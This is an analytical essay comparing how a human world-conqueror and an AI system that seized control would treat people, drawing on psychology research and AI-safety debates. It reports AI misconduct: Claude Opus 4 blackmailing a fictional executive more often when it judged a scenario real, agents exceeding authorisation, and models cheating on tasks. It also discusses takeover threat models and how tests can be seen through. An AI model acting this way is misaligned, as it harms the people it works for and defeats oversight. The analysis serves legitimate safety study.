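Volunteers in these experiments know they are being studied, which can make them behave better than they otherwise would, because few people want to look greedy, but can also make them behave worse. In the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, Philip Zimbardo randomly made some students guards and others prisoners, and the guards forced prisoners to do press-ups and sleep on concrete. The guards may have been doing what the researchers seemed to want, although for decades people cited the experiment as proof that power makes ordinary people cruel. Zimbardo's team had briefed the guards on creating a sense of powerlessness, and one of his assistants was recorded urging a reluctant guard to be tougher.

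Sturm and Antonakis think that in much of the research on power, asking people to imagine being powerful also hints at how they should act. Bendahan and colleagues partly avoided this problem by telling leaders what everyone considered responsible, which should have encouraged them to behave well. Many behaved badly anyway, which makes the result more convincing. Good behavior would have been much weaker evidence, since leaders might have kept to the norm only because the researchers would see their choices.

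The sums were also small. In 2019, Andrea Larney and colleagues pooled studies with different stakes and found that people gave away a slightly smaller share when more money was involved. But even the largest of these stakes were far smaller than control of a country, and no volunteer could have starved anyone. The volunteers were also constrained by knowing that they would be ordinary students again when the session ended.

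AI models can recognise tests too. In 2025 Anthropic gave several models access to the email of a fictional company, where they could learn that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, researchers told the model to consider whether the situation was real. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was a test. The runs may have differed in other ways, so belief may not explain the whole gap. But the gap is large enough that good conduct in an obvious test is weak evidence of how a model would act when it thinks the situation is real. In 2026 some AI agents went beyond what their operators had authorised, but that does not show how a system in control of the world would treat people.

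Davidson's commenters discussed what a better test might look like. One compared Claude to an alien that lands on Earth and realises people will kill it if it isn't nice, so it would show its real values only once it had absolute power. Another replied that, if this were true, Claude 3.5 should become much less nice when fooled into believing it had taken control of the world. He asked whether there was any evidence of that, and nobody offered any. The first commenter expected the model to keep playing its friendly character, but added that the system behind this character could simulate bad ones too.

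Such a test would be valuable only if the model were really fooled. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has good values and a 50% chance that it merely behaves well while it lacks power. A model with good values behaves well in the test with a probability of 0.95. A pretender does so with a probability of 0.95 if it sees through the deception and 0.10 if it doesn't. If *d* is the chance that it sees through the deception, a pretender behaves well with a probability of

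0.95*d* + 0.10(1 − *d*)

If *d* is 0.1, this comes to 0.185, and good behaviour raises our confidence in the model's values from 50% to about 84%. If *d* is 0.9, it comes to 0.865, and our confidence rises only to 52%. (All these figures are invented.) Bad behaviour would still be informative in the second case, lowering our confidence to about 27%, because a model with good values would seldom misbehave even if it thought nobody was watching.

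Making *d* small would be difficult. Taking over the world would produce many news reports, messages and requests for decisions, and a capable model could check them against each other. A researcher also couldn't rely on asking the model whether it believed the story, since a pretender would have a reason to lie.

The commenters also disagreed about what a good result would mean. One argued that if a system plays the same role in every relevant situation, that role is what the system is, and calling it a mask has no testable consequences. Another answered that taking over the world may differ so much from the situations in the model's training that its good record would no longer apply. The commenter who had compared Claude to an alien thought a system able to rule the world would be far more capable than Claude 3.5 and might have a very different mind. If so, even an experiment that completely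 deceived a model would test only that model.

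## Who would seize such power

Researchers gave power to the volunteers in these experiments, but a world conqueror would have to want it, override everyone who objected and beat any rival who tried the same thing. Some kinds of people are more likely than others to do all this. So even if we knew exactly how the average person would use absolute power, we could be badly wrong about how a conqueror would use it.

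Suppose that 1% of people have some dangerous trait, such as enjoying other people's pain, and that the trait makes a person 20 times as likely to seize the world. Among 10,000 people, 100 have the trait and 9,900 don't. If we give each person without it one lottery ticket and each person with it 20, the 100 hold 2,000 of the 11,900 tickets, or about 17%. In general, if a proportion *p* of people have a trait that makes seizing power *r* times as likely, their share of those who seize it is

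*pr* / (*pr* + 1 − *p*)

Several weaker effects can multiply to produce a factor of about 20. For example, a trait might make people 2.7 times as likely to want to rule, make those who want to rule 2.7 times as likely to try, and make those who try 2.7 times as likely to win. But a trait that helps at one stage can hurt at another. If recklessness made people with the trait only half as likely as others to win, the total factor would fall to about 3.6, and their share of conquerors would fall from 17% to about 4%.

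We can use the same formula to check Seth Herd's estimate of a 1–10% chance that a truly horrible person ends up in charge. If 1% of people are truly horrible, a 1% chance means they are no more likely than anyone else to seize power, and a 10% chance means they are 11 times as likely. If 3% of people are, a 10% chance means they are only 3.6 times as likely. His estimate therefore depends on how common such people are and how much their character helps them seize power.

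### How common callous and destructive attitudes are

*Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) considers what might happen if cruel people controlled very advanced technology. It focuses on four overlapping traits that psychologists call the *dark tetrad*. Sadists enjoy other people's suffering, and psychopaths are callous, bold and impulsive. Machiavellian people manipulate others to get ahead, and narcissists overestimate their own importance and crave admiration. Everyone has these traits to some degree, so any count of "psychopaths" depends on where we draw the line.

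*Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 16 samples totalling 11,497 people and estimated that 4.5% of adults are psychopaths. The figure drops to 1.2% with a well-known checklist that critics say relies too much on criminal behaviour. *What is malevolence?*, a longer essay that followed Althaus and Baumann's, describes an even larger gap for narcissistic personality disorder. In one sample of 43,093 American adults, 6.2% had the disorder if the diagnosis required at least one symptom to cause them problems, but only 1.0% did if it required every symptom to. The higher figure is probably more relevant here, because a narcissist who functions well has a better chance of gaining power.

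A diagnosis doesn't show what someone would like to do to other people. In one survey, more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries answered more direct questions about this.

| Statement (paraphrased) | Answer | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| I would take a punch if someone I dislike got two | Agree | 21.1% |
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree | 16.7% |
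| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree | 11.8% |
| I find it hard to see someone suffering | Disagree | 11.4% |

One person in six surveyed claims to want somebody to suffer even if it would do him terrible harm himself. A few may have been joking, though people have more reason to hide such wishes than to invent them. But the survey's phrase "some people" could mean a violent former husband or a war criminal, and the answers don't show whether a respondent has a grudge of that kind or blames a whole nation for his troubles. A ruler with the narrower grudge might torment a handful of enemies and treat everyone else well, while one who blamed a nation could do enormous harm.

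Far fewer people give dark answers throughout. On the survey designers' website, where anyone can take the test, about 3% of people averaged at least 4 out of 5. Someone who agreed with every dark statement and disagreed with every kind one would score 4. Everyone in this sample chose to take a test of their own dark side, so they may not be typical.

Another line of research is closer to claim C, that an absolute ruler would probably destroy or replace most people. In *The “Need for Chaos” and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors*, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux (2023) used eight American surveys, with 10,921 people in total, to measure how much people want the existing order destroyed to make way for a new beginning. Their scale includes questions about whether people fantasise about a natural disaster that wipes out most of humanity so that a small group can start again, and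 whether they get a kick out of disasters in foreign countries.

Estimates of how many people feel this way vary widely. According to Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn*, Arceneaux and his team concluded in 2021 that about 15% of Americans gravitate toward chaos. An earlier draft of the research, *A “Need for Chaos” and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, said that such motives had "some hold" in up to 40%. Yet the most common score on the original scale was the lowest possible. Many people seem to feel this desire slightly, but few strongly. Vasco Grilo's reply to Geoffrey Miller also applies, since fantasising about a disaster is very different from being willing to cause one.

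The desire may not last, either. Petersen and colleagues think it develops when people who crave status, and tend to seek it through intimidation, feel that society has pushed them aside. Such people want to overturn the social order so that they can rise in the new one. A man who ruled the world would already be at the top, so he might lose interest in destroying the existing order.

Other people enjoy destruction for its own sake, and success would give them no reason to stop. Bertrams and Krispenz (2026), in *Initial examination of the Need for Chaos (Revised) Scale in German*, surveyed 817 German speakers and found that enjoying destruction and wanting to rebuild were separate but correlated attitudes. People who scored high on the scale tended to be more psychopathic and more willing to use illegal and violent means for political ends. This is a reason to expect more of them among people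 who attempt a takeover, though people who feel like outsiders may have fewer chances to succeed.

### Whether leaders differ from other people

To estimate *r*, we need to know how much these traits help people gain power. Althaus and Baumann write that malevolent people often rise to power, and they name Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein and several other dictators. A list of infamous rulers can't show how often cruel people succeed. Althaus and Baumann also warn that historians may notice signs of cruelty in leaders who caused disasters and overlook the same signs in leaders who did good.

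Studies of ordinary leaders avoid this problem, and the effects they find are small. For *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) analysed 92 studies of psychopathy and leadership, according to Medical Xpress (2018), and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were "somewhat more likely" to become leaders, although the link was weak. They wrote in an account published by SPSP that the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath, but that organisations fail to screen such people out, at least among men. Women tend to be penalised for behaving in stereotypically male ways.

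Narcissists are also more likely to become leaders, though they are no better at leading. *Narcissism and Leadership*, another review that pooled earlier studies, attributes their advantage to extraversion. They talk more and seem confident, so other people put them in charge. Someone who gained control through an obedient AI system would have fewer people to impress, so this advantage might disappear.

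Other evidence suggests a stronger effect. In the samples that Sanz-García and colleagues pooled, the rate of psychopathy was 4.5% overall but 12.9% in certain professional groups, including managers and executives. This would make people with psychopathy about three times as likely as average to hold such jobs. But the professional samples were few and included people who led nobody. *What is malevolence?* also cites a study in which candidates for German state parliaments scored 0.5 to 0.7 points higher than German students on a five-point scale of dark traits. That is a large gap, but students do not represent the public well.

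These managers and candidates applied for jobs or stood in elections, where a reputation for cruelty can ruin someone's chances, rather than seizing power. Althaus and Baumann argue that where the rule of law has collapsed, people who are reluctant to murder and betray are at a considerable disadvantage. Three of the autocrats they consider relatively benign did not have to fight their way to the top: Marcus Aurelius inherited his position from the emperor who had adopted him, Franco chose Juan Carlos I of Spain as his successor, and Mikhail Gorbachev's colleagues picked him. Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, also on their list, rose through war, so a violent route doesn't always produce a ruler like Stalin. Still, the value of *r* for a coup or a world takeover may be much higher than any study of managers suggests.

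The impulsive side of psychopathy is associated more with prison and homelessness than with high office. A takeover would require patience and secrecy, so it would favour someone callous but self-controlled. Althaus and Baumann think such people are more dangerous than impulsive psychopaths. They are also harder to study, because researchers have often recruited psychopaths in prisons and so have mostly studied those who were caught.

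Some dark traits should worry us less than others once a conqueror has won. Davidson points out that people with such traits often treat others badly as a means to an end. A Machiavellian manager who lies to win a promotion has no reason to lie for one when he owns the company. A sadist, however, wants the suffering itself. So we can't use one value of *r* for "dark traits" as a whole to conclude that every such ruler would be cruel.

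A takeover would also favour people who are certain that they are right, because anyone with ordinary doubts about his own judgement would hesitate to impose it on eight billion people. *What is malevolence?* notes that people with dark traits can have sincere moral convictions. Stalin repeatedly risked prison for communism before he had any power, and a narcissist may truly believe that only he can save the world. This counts against Herd's view that honest advice would correct a ruler's mistakes, because the ruler who most needs the advice may have won partly by ignoring people who told him to stop.

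A commenter on *What is malevolence?* doubts that personal character explains much of history. He argues that colonialism lasted about as long as it benefited the dominant group, largely regardless of how kind the people involved were. If he is right, we should be less confident that leaders' cruelty caused past atrocities. But a ruler who needs no profits and has no rivals would not face the same incentives.

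### What people say they would do

We could ask people what they would do in a conqueror's place instead of inferring his wishes from personality tests. In 2008, after Robin Hanson suggested that Eliezer Yudkowsky was trying to take over the world, Yudkowsky asked Hanson to imagine being given unlimited power. Yudkowsky argued that someone with such power would have no need to crush his enemies or watch his subjects for signs of revolt, so if he did these things anyway, he would just be a tyrant who enjoys power. Even if he did nothing, he would be choosing to leave sick people sick.

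Hanson said he would make no sudden moves and would think very carefully before doing anything. One reader objected that about 100 people die every minute. Another said that he himself would make everyone constantly happy and reprogram their minds to approve of whatever he did. He seems to have meant this kindly, and thought that nobody would then need free will, but most people would dread such a plan.

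*So you've taken over the world*, a more recent essay, advises the head of an AI project who has taken over the world almost by accident. When his project was a few weeks ahead of its competitors, an AI system advised him to cripple their research with cyberattacks to avoid an estimated 25% chance that everyone would die, and further steps led to the takeover. The essay tells him to spend the first day choosing a council of people he admires and arranging for them to take charge within a month unless he changes the plan. He should then guarantee other people important rights and avoid irreversible decisions. The essay warns that his advisers may be too frightened to be honest and that power may corrupt him.

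This conqueror never longed to rule, so a takeover of this kind might select much less strongly for cruelty than a coup would. It would still select for willingness to attack others, because a project leader who received the same advice and refused would not have become a conqueror.

These answers are weak evidence about a real conqueror. The essay's writer can't imagine plausible circumstances in which taking over would be the right move, and so is probably not the kind of person who would do it. Someone who did plan to seize power could give equally excellent answers, and *What is malevolence?* says that a clever person could hide dark traits from any existing test. Even sincere answers may not predict much, since Bendahan's students broke the norm they had just endorsed.

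Good intentions and bad ones could also look alike for a long time after the takeover. Hanson's caution is sensible, but a tyrant could claim for decades that he was still thinking carefully. The essay suggests a step that is harder to fake, giving some people protection so secure that the ruler couldn't destroy them even if he became angry with them. This would show real goodwill, but it would also end his absolute power, so the most convincing evidence of his character would come from someone who was no longer the kind of ruler we are trying to predict.

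### Davidson's comparison of two conquerors

Selection also matters when comparing a human takeover with an AI takeover. Davidson expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person does. But neither the average AI system nor the average person would take over the world, so we have to compare the AI systems that would with the people who would.

Davidson illustrates this with a graph of two bell curves, one for human values and one for AI values, and a line showing how bad an agent's values must be before it seizes power. In the following example, the numbers are invented and higher scores mean better values. Human values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation (spread) of 1, while AI values have a mean of 1 and a spread of 3. The AI curve is wider because we know roughly what people care about, such as friendship, love and games, but are much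 less sure what an AI system would want.

Now suppose that only agents with a score below −1 seize power. For a normal distribution with mean μ and spread σ, the average score of those below a cut-off *c* is

μ − σ · φ(*z*)/Φ(*z*), where *z* = (*c* − μ)/σ

Here φ(*z*) is the height of the standard bell curve at *z*, and Φ(*z*) is the share of the curve that lies below *z*.

| | Mean of the whole group | *z* | Share below −1 | Mean of those below −1 |
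|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0 | −1 | 16% | −1.5 |
| AI systems | 1 | −0.67 | 25% | −2.8 |

The AI systems are better than people on average, but those that seize power are worse than the people who do. This is because the AI curve is so wide that many AI systems fall far below the line, while most people below it are only just below. If the AI curve had a spread of 1, the AI systems that seized power would average about −1.4, slightly better than the human conquerors. They become worse than the human conquerors once the spread exceeds about 1.25. Davidson doubts that AI values will be as alien as a very wide curve implies, and he also suspects that the bad end of the human curve is longer than he drew it.

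His next, more important correction to the graph is that whether someone seizes power depends mostly on restraint and only partly on what they ultimately want. Restraint here means a commitment to cooperate and to respect the law and other people's freedom. A person who longs to cure every disease also has a reason to take over the world, and may refrain only because he thinks it would be wrong.

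To include this, suppose that an agent seizes power if its restraint is more than one standard deviation below the average for its group, whatever its values are. Let ρ be the correlation between restraint and good values, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always go together. If both follow bell curves, the average values of those who seize power are

μ − 1.53ρσ

which is −1.53ρ for people and 1 − 4.58ρ for AI systems.

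| Correlation ρ | People who seize power | AI systems that seize power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | −0.31 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | −0.76 | −1.29 |
| 0.8 | −1.22 | −2.66 |

With a weak correlation, the AI systems that seize power are again better than the people who do, although the two bell curves for values haven't changed. The ranking switches at a correlation of about 0.33. Nobody has measured this correlation for the kind of AI system that could take over, so we can't use the model to determine which takeover would be worse.

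The correlation could also differ between people and AI systems. Davidson expects a human conqueror to be self-obsessed and have dark traits, and psychopathy combines a lack of concern for others with a disregard for rules. If ρ is 0.5 for people and 0.2 for AI systems, the human conquerors average −0.76 and the AI ones 0.08. If we swap the correlations, the human conquerors average −0.31 and the AI ones −1.29. Davidson thinks that if a system didn't accept human control, the attempt to give it good values would probably have gone less well too. But he suggests that control may be difficult for reasons that don't affect values, which would keep the correlation low.

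Selection may also be stricter for one group than for the other. If only the least restrained person in a thousand would seize power, the average for human conquerors becomes −3.37ρ, which is −0.67 instead of −0.31 at a correlation of 0.2. But perhaps only a few dozen people will ever be in a position to take over the world with AI, and the least restrained of them may not be very unusual.

Comparing averages can also hide the worst outcomes. Davidson thinks people are more likely than AI systems to do harm out of sadism or revenge. A group of human conquerors could be better on average than a group of AI systems and still include more who would torture people for pleasure. For anyone who fears that most, the share of conquerors who are sadists matters more than the bell curves, and that share depends on the unknown factor *r*.

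## What carries over to AI takeover

Davidson's comparison depends on who would seize the world and how they would treat people afterwards. Nearly all the evidence about how conquerors treat people comes from human beings. We can use it to predict what an AI system would do only where the causes of human behavior would also operate in the system.

### The conqueror and the paperclip maximiser

The sceptic in the discussion of Davidson saw no reason to expect better from a brutal conqueror than from a paperclip maximiser. That argument has four premises:

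1. A brutal conqueror is mostly indifferent to whether other people live or die.
2. An AI system that wants only paperclips is indifferent to this too.
3. An indifferent agent with absolute power gets rid of people whenever it gains by doing so.
4. The conqueror and the AI system would gain by getting rid of people in about the same circumstances.

If all four premises are true, we should expect the same treatment from both. The second is true by definition, and the third only describes what indifference means. The first and fourth are open to doubt.

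"Indifferent" can mean not caring whether people are happy or not caring whether they exist. A slave trader may not care whether his captives are happy, but he would be ruined if they all died. The same distinction applies to the optimist's point that rulers want love or submission. A tyrant who enjoys seeing people cower is indifferent to their happiness but still wants them to exist, whereas a paperclip maximiser cares about neither.

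The sceptic replied that AI companions could take people's place, and that their company would not be a mere simulation, since a mind made of silicon is as real as one made of flesh. AI companions would remove some of the ruler's reasons for keeping people alive, but not all of them. A machine may well be better than people at witty conversation, but it can't take the place of those who once laughed at him if he wants them to admit that they were wrong. A ruler who wants to convert the world to his religion may also doubt that machines have souls to save.

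The fourth premise holds for some pairs of conquerors and AI systems but fails for others. A paperclip maximiser can turn every extra tonne of matter into paperclips, so every living person is in its way. A conqueror who wants palaces and parades has no use for the land under a remote mountain village, so he will leave the villagers alone if he is truly indifferent to them. But some human aims are just as boundless, such as filling the galaxies with monuments, and an AI system might have modest ones.

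The other reply was that humanity could recover if there were survivors, but not from extinction. The commenter thought that almost nothing is as bad as extinction, though he made an exception for endless torture. His reply concerns how bad the result would be, so it challenges none of the premises. If a terrible regime had a 1% chance of collapsing in any given century, it would more likely than not be gone within 7,000 years, which is horribly long but short compared with how long our species might last. However, a ruler who doesn't age and whose soldiers are machines might cut the chance of collapse to almost nothing. The reply also favours a human takeover only if people are more likely to survive it than an AI takeover, since survivors of an AI takeover might recover too.

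### What people and AI systems would share

The table lists some features of past rulers and whether we should expect each one in a person who uses AI to take over the world and in an AI system that takes over by itself.

| Feature of past rulers | Human conqueror | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Treats people worse when it no longer needs their work | Likely, unless he cares about them | Likely, unless it cares about them |
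| Has other uses for what people occupy | Sometimes | Likely if its goals are very large |
| Attacks possible rivals | Likely until his power is secure | Likely until its power is secure |
| Wants love, company or admiration | Likely | Unclear |
| Takes revenge or enjoys cruelty | Sometimes | Probably seldom |
| Grows old and dies | Perhaps not, with advanced medicine | No |

The first three features carry over best because they depend very little on what kind of mind the ruler has. The Malaysian landowners stopped giving feasts once they had combine harvesters because their neighbours' work had become less useful to them. Any agent that looks after people only because it needs their work has the same reason to stop. Nate Soares (2023), in *But why would the AI kill us?*, gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The United States had about 26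 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million by 1960. Most of the remaining horses are alive because some people enjoy having them around. The decline didn't require anyone to hate horses, and much of it happened because farmers stopped breeding them.

Evidence about how power affects the human mind carries over much less well. An AI system has no testosterone, and we have no particular reason to think it would resent subjects who obeyed without respecting it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that our suspicion of people who seek power comes from human history and psychology. Many people value power and status for their own sake, and we have learned to expect them to make excuses for abusing power. An AI system might seek power only because it is useful for nearly any goal. Carlsmith adds that, on a simple view of intelligent agents as sets of goals competing for resources,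 people seek power for the same reason. On that view, we can't call the AI system bad merely because it wants to rule. We would have to object to its goals or to what it is willing to do for them.

An AI system's lack of human motives would remove some dangers. Another of Davidson's commenters listed reasons people have for hurting each other, including envy, religious dogma, revenge, sexual desire and the preservation of traditions. Making people suffer does not help achieve most goals, so an AI system without these motives would seldom have a reason to do it. But it might acquire some of them from human writing, and the version of GPT-4o that Betley and colleagues trained on flawed code wrote about killing its opponents.

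It would also remove some protections. A third commenter thought Stalin would be better than a paperclip maximiser because a human tyrant has to sleep, wants love and approval, has one body that others can harm, and will eventually die, perhaps leaving power to kinder children. Someone replied that a person with obedient superhuman AI might function as though he never slept, become immortal and be almost impossible to assassinate. Most of these protections are biological limits that the ruler would want to remove. He would have less reason to remove his wish for love, because he would probably see it as part of himself.

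Commenters also disagreed about how far a human tyrant's bad intentions would reach. One argued that people who crave power can have terrible goals for what happens around them but seldom care what happens in other galaxies, so in the worst likely case, life near the dictator would be bad and most of the universe would be fine. Another answered that plenty of people have ugly beliefs about how everyone should live, and that a ruler who wanted to survive as long as possible would send out machines to gather all the matter within reach rather than leave it to others. This dispute hardly matters for the eight billion people alive now, because they all live on the dictator's planet, where even the more hopeful commenter expected things to go badly.

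### Habits from training and the pressure to behave

Companies reward AI models for being helpful and honest, and they supervise this training more closely than anyone supervised the upbringing of any conqueror in history. To judge how much the training would affect an AI's behavior after a takeover, we have to separate the habits it leaves behind from the pressure that keeps the system behaving well.

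An AI system that ruled the world would no longer be under pressure to behave well, because it would have no customers and no owner who could retrain it. One of Davidson's commenters compared today's AI models to large restaurant chains, which often serve customers better than a single owner does because they have more reputation to lose. Another agreed that this matters a great deal, since one model's misconduct reflects on millions of copies of it and on the company that made it. An AI's good record under that pressure wouldn't show how it would treat people once it ruled them, just as a king's kindness to the farmers who feed his army doesn't show how he would treat people he didn't need.

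Some of an AI's habits might last through a takeover. AI models learn in detail what people value from human writing, and a takeover wouldn't erase that understanding. But an AI could understand what we value without caring about it, and even one that cared might do so in a way we would hate. One commenter imagined a far more capable Claude that still wanted to be nice but decided that people would be happiest locked up safely and drugged into permanent bliss.

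Other habits might make things worse. Davidson acknowledges that future training may involve many automatically scored tasks, such as programming and AI research, that reward whatever makes a system productive and successful. A system that took over with drives formed this way might use the future in a way people would find almost worthless. One commenter thought Davidson's optimism would be right if developers kept to imitating human text and light fine-tuning. But he expected them to use much more training that rewards results, and they have since done so.

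Training can also produce the wrong goal without anyone noticing. Researchers trained a network to recognise skin cancer in photographs, but it learned to look for the rulers that doctors had often laid beside cancerous growths. It did well until someone showed it different pictures. Once researchers found the mistake, they could describe it in plain words. The commenter who raised such cases guessed that the mistaken goals of more complex systems would be harder to understand, but he knew of no strong evidence for this.

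### Options that training never offered

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a superhuman AI system built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. A critical reply, *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* (2025), gives this reading of their main argument. Developers train an AI system on tasks they can grade, in situations where it can't cause a disaster. The system then becomes far more capable and perhaps gains control of weapons that could overthrow governments. It can now do things that were impossible in training, such as replacing people with puppets that say "you are so helpful." Developers never had a chance to penalise this behaviour, and humanity would not survive most of the outcomes the system might reach.

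An AI's record, like a past ruler's, covers only the options it had, so we can't tell from it whether the AI would behave well or badly once it had new ones.

The critical reply offers two kinds of evidence that good conduct might extend to new options. The first is how people have responded to contraception, which evolution hadn't prepared them for. Some use it to have fewer children, but most people still want children, and usually want their own rather than those of a genetically superior donor, so the old goal of passing on genes has partly survived. The second is that AI models trained to follow instructions using only questions in English also followed instructions in other languages and in programming.

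Neither example is very close to absolute power. People in most rich countries now have fewer than two children on average, so the goal that survived contraception is much weaker than the one evolution would have favoured. A model that moves from English to French faces new material, but its user can still switch it off. This example shows that a habit can extend well beyond its training, but not that it would survive the loss of all supervision.

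The reply's stronger suggestion is to avoid the big jump. Developers would start with a system they can trust with research tasks that take a human expert twelve months, ask it to build one they can trust with twenty-four-month tasks, and so on. Each system would only have to produce a slightly more capable successor, and none would need to rule the world. One critic objected that this assumes the developers can already judge whether the first system is trustworthy. He recalled a simulated robot hand that human graders rewarded for grasping a ball when it had only positioned itself to look that way. Arguments for an alignment plan could mislead graders in the same way, and at that time Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks.

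Even if the gradual plan is a good way to prevent a takeover, it gives us little reason to expect good treatment after one. A system that seized the world against its developers' wishes would already have stopped following their instructions, so we couldn't use its earlier obedience to predict that it would treat people well.

The critical reply also proposes a "god emperor test", which an AI system passes if it would keep democratic institutions in power even when it could rule as it liked. The reply's writer thinks most people would fail, including ethical ones. When he was a student, a friend who seemed kind said he would, given the chance, kill everyone and replace them with matter arranged to feel as much pleasure as possible. This is one student's answer to a hypothetical question, but it describes a person who might cause extinction without hating anyone or wanting anything for himself,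 and no amount of safety or wealth would change his reasons.

### Winning is a separate question

Writers on AI often cite historical conquests, usually to show that a takeover could succeed. In 2020 Kokotajlo described three that happened within a few decades of each other:

- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later he took the Aztec capital with about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local allies.
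- Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and a plague, and captured its emperor.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, although some of his enemies had more cannon than he did.

Kokotajlo infers that a small force can sometimes conquer a large part of the world with few resources, little local knowledge and only moderately better technology and cunning, even while its members fight each other. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he said he was responding to a model of how a military takeover would work that he considered simplistic. One reader of the original post thought European diseases explained the Spanish victories. Kokotajlo answered that smallpox struck the Aztecs only after Cortés had got a long way, that it killed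 Cortés's allies too, and that Afonso had no such help from disease.

If Kokotajlo is right, an AI system might not need godlike technology to win. We can't infer from this how it would treat people afterwards, because conquerors who won in similar ways then behaved very differently. The Normans beat a larger kingdom in 1066, replaced most of its landowners and kept the peasants working. British settlers in Australia wanted land for sheep, and the Aboriginal population collapsed. The Spaniards wanted gold and labour, so they forced the people they had conquered to supply both. Afonso wanted to control trade, and he left the great empires inland standing. (His limited aim didn't make him gentle, since he had thousands of Muslims killed when he took Goa in 1510.)

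The Spaniards' treatment of their local allies does bear on what follows a takeover. Cortés could not have taken the Aztec capital without these allies, but the Spaniards later broke their treaties with them and took control of the whole region. The landowners' feasts followed the same pattern, with much less at stake. A group that helps an AI system or a human conqueror win should not assume that its usefulness will protect it afterwards.

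### Power to act and power over people

*AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines the inference that if an AI system gains power, people lose it. Bales distinguishes *power-to*, the ability to do a wide range of things, from *power-over*, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't. When one person dominates another, the other is worse off by definition. But when someone gets rich by inventing a cure for cancer, both the inventor and the patients gain power-to. The usual reason for expecting AI systems to seek power is that it would help them achieve almost any goal. This is a reason to seek power-to, so we need a further argument to show that people would lose out.

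An AI system might want power over people to use their work or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that this applies only within a "Goldilocks zone" of ability. A weak system couldn't control people, and a very strong one would gain little from their work and have little to fear from them. Even a system inside the zone might do better by trading with people than by forcing them, since force invites retaliation.

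An absolute ruler is beyond the top of this zone, because he neither needs nor fears anyone. An AI system that wants power only as a means would lose its main reasons to dominate people in that position. A person who enjoys giving orders would still have a reason to, so a human takeover looks worse in this respect.

The danger from an AI system beyond the zone would come from what it did with the world's resources. Bales thinks this depends on whether its goals are *broadly scoped*, meaning they cover long periods and large scales. A system that has to advise on one share purchase within the next minute has no use for vast resources, but one that has to make as much money as possible, with no limit on how or when, may always find a use for more. If its goals are broad enough, a system could take the resources people need to live, even if it never gave anyone an order.

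It might also take nearly everything and still leave people enough to live well. In one of Bales's scenarios, people keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. People would then have no say in most of what happened. Bales counts this as a form of disempowerment, which he calls *disenfranchisement*, but it would be far better than extinction. He considers the arguments for expecting boundless goals speculative and is sceptical that AI systems would seek power insatiably.

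### Would slight concern be enough?

If an AI system did have boundless goals, people might still survive because it cared about them a little. Soares sets this possibility aside at first and asks what a completely indifferent system would do. Living things contain energy that it could use, and it could take them as well as the asteroids. If it enclosed the Sun to collect the light, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superhuman system might build another, and killing them would probably be easier than watching them forever.

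Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that the important question is how much the system would gain. He guessed that keeping the Earth habitable would delay its expansion by something closer to a month than a year, and would use up between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people would spend more than that on treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they don't believe in. Even a tiny preference for or against our survival would outweigh such a small gain. Christiano still put the chance of billions of deaths in an AI takeover at about 50%, mainly because AI systems might fight each other or might be too weak to win without killing people.

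Soares answered that he had only been explaining what indifference would lead to. He thought it moderately likely that an AI system would care slightly about something like humans, but expected it to build an improved version instead of keeping us. People who set out to preserve nature might likewise change it to stop wild animals from suffering. This is the same worry cousin_it had about a ruler who prefers creatures of his own design.

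In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt tried to put numbers on all this. He thought there was an 85% chance that an AI system that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that slight concern exists and suffices. After adjusting for stronger concern and other possibilities, he reached these guesses:

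| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The system wants to kill or alter people | 8% chance that many die | 4% |
| The takeover itself | About 25% of people on average, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 5% |
| All causes | About 50% of people on average | About 25% |

The average of 50% combines a 25% chance that everyone dies with a 75% chance that about 35% do. Greenblatt counts someone as dead if the system changes them without their informed consent into effectively a different person, so rewiring everyone to approve of the system would count as extinction. He calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. In an earlier comment on Soares's post, he had put the chance of extinction at one in three, and he later revised his estimate of the chance that more than 99%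 of people die, lowering it from 50% to about 20%.

He gives three reasons why slight concern might fail. An impatient system might refuse to wait even a month. Several systems might be racing each other, so that any system that slowed down to spare people would lose. Or a system might never get round to sparing them, since people and organisations often neglect easy tasks that hardly matter to them. The last reason applies equally to a human ruler who wishes people well but is busy governing a galaxy. Slight concern also does little to prevent deaths during the takeover, when killing people might decide who wins.

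A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* objected that caring slightly about something doesn't mean giving it a small share of what you have. If he valued peaches at $5 and apples at five cents, and didn't care about variety, he would buy only peaches rather than fill 1% of his pantry with apples. Suppose that an AI system has to give up one galaxy out of a billion to save the Earth. If it values the Earth at half a galaxy, it cares about us quite a lot and still lets us die.

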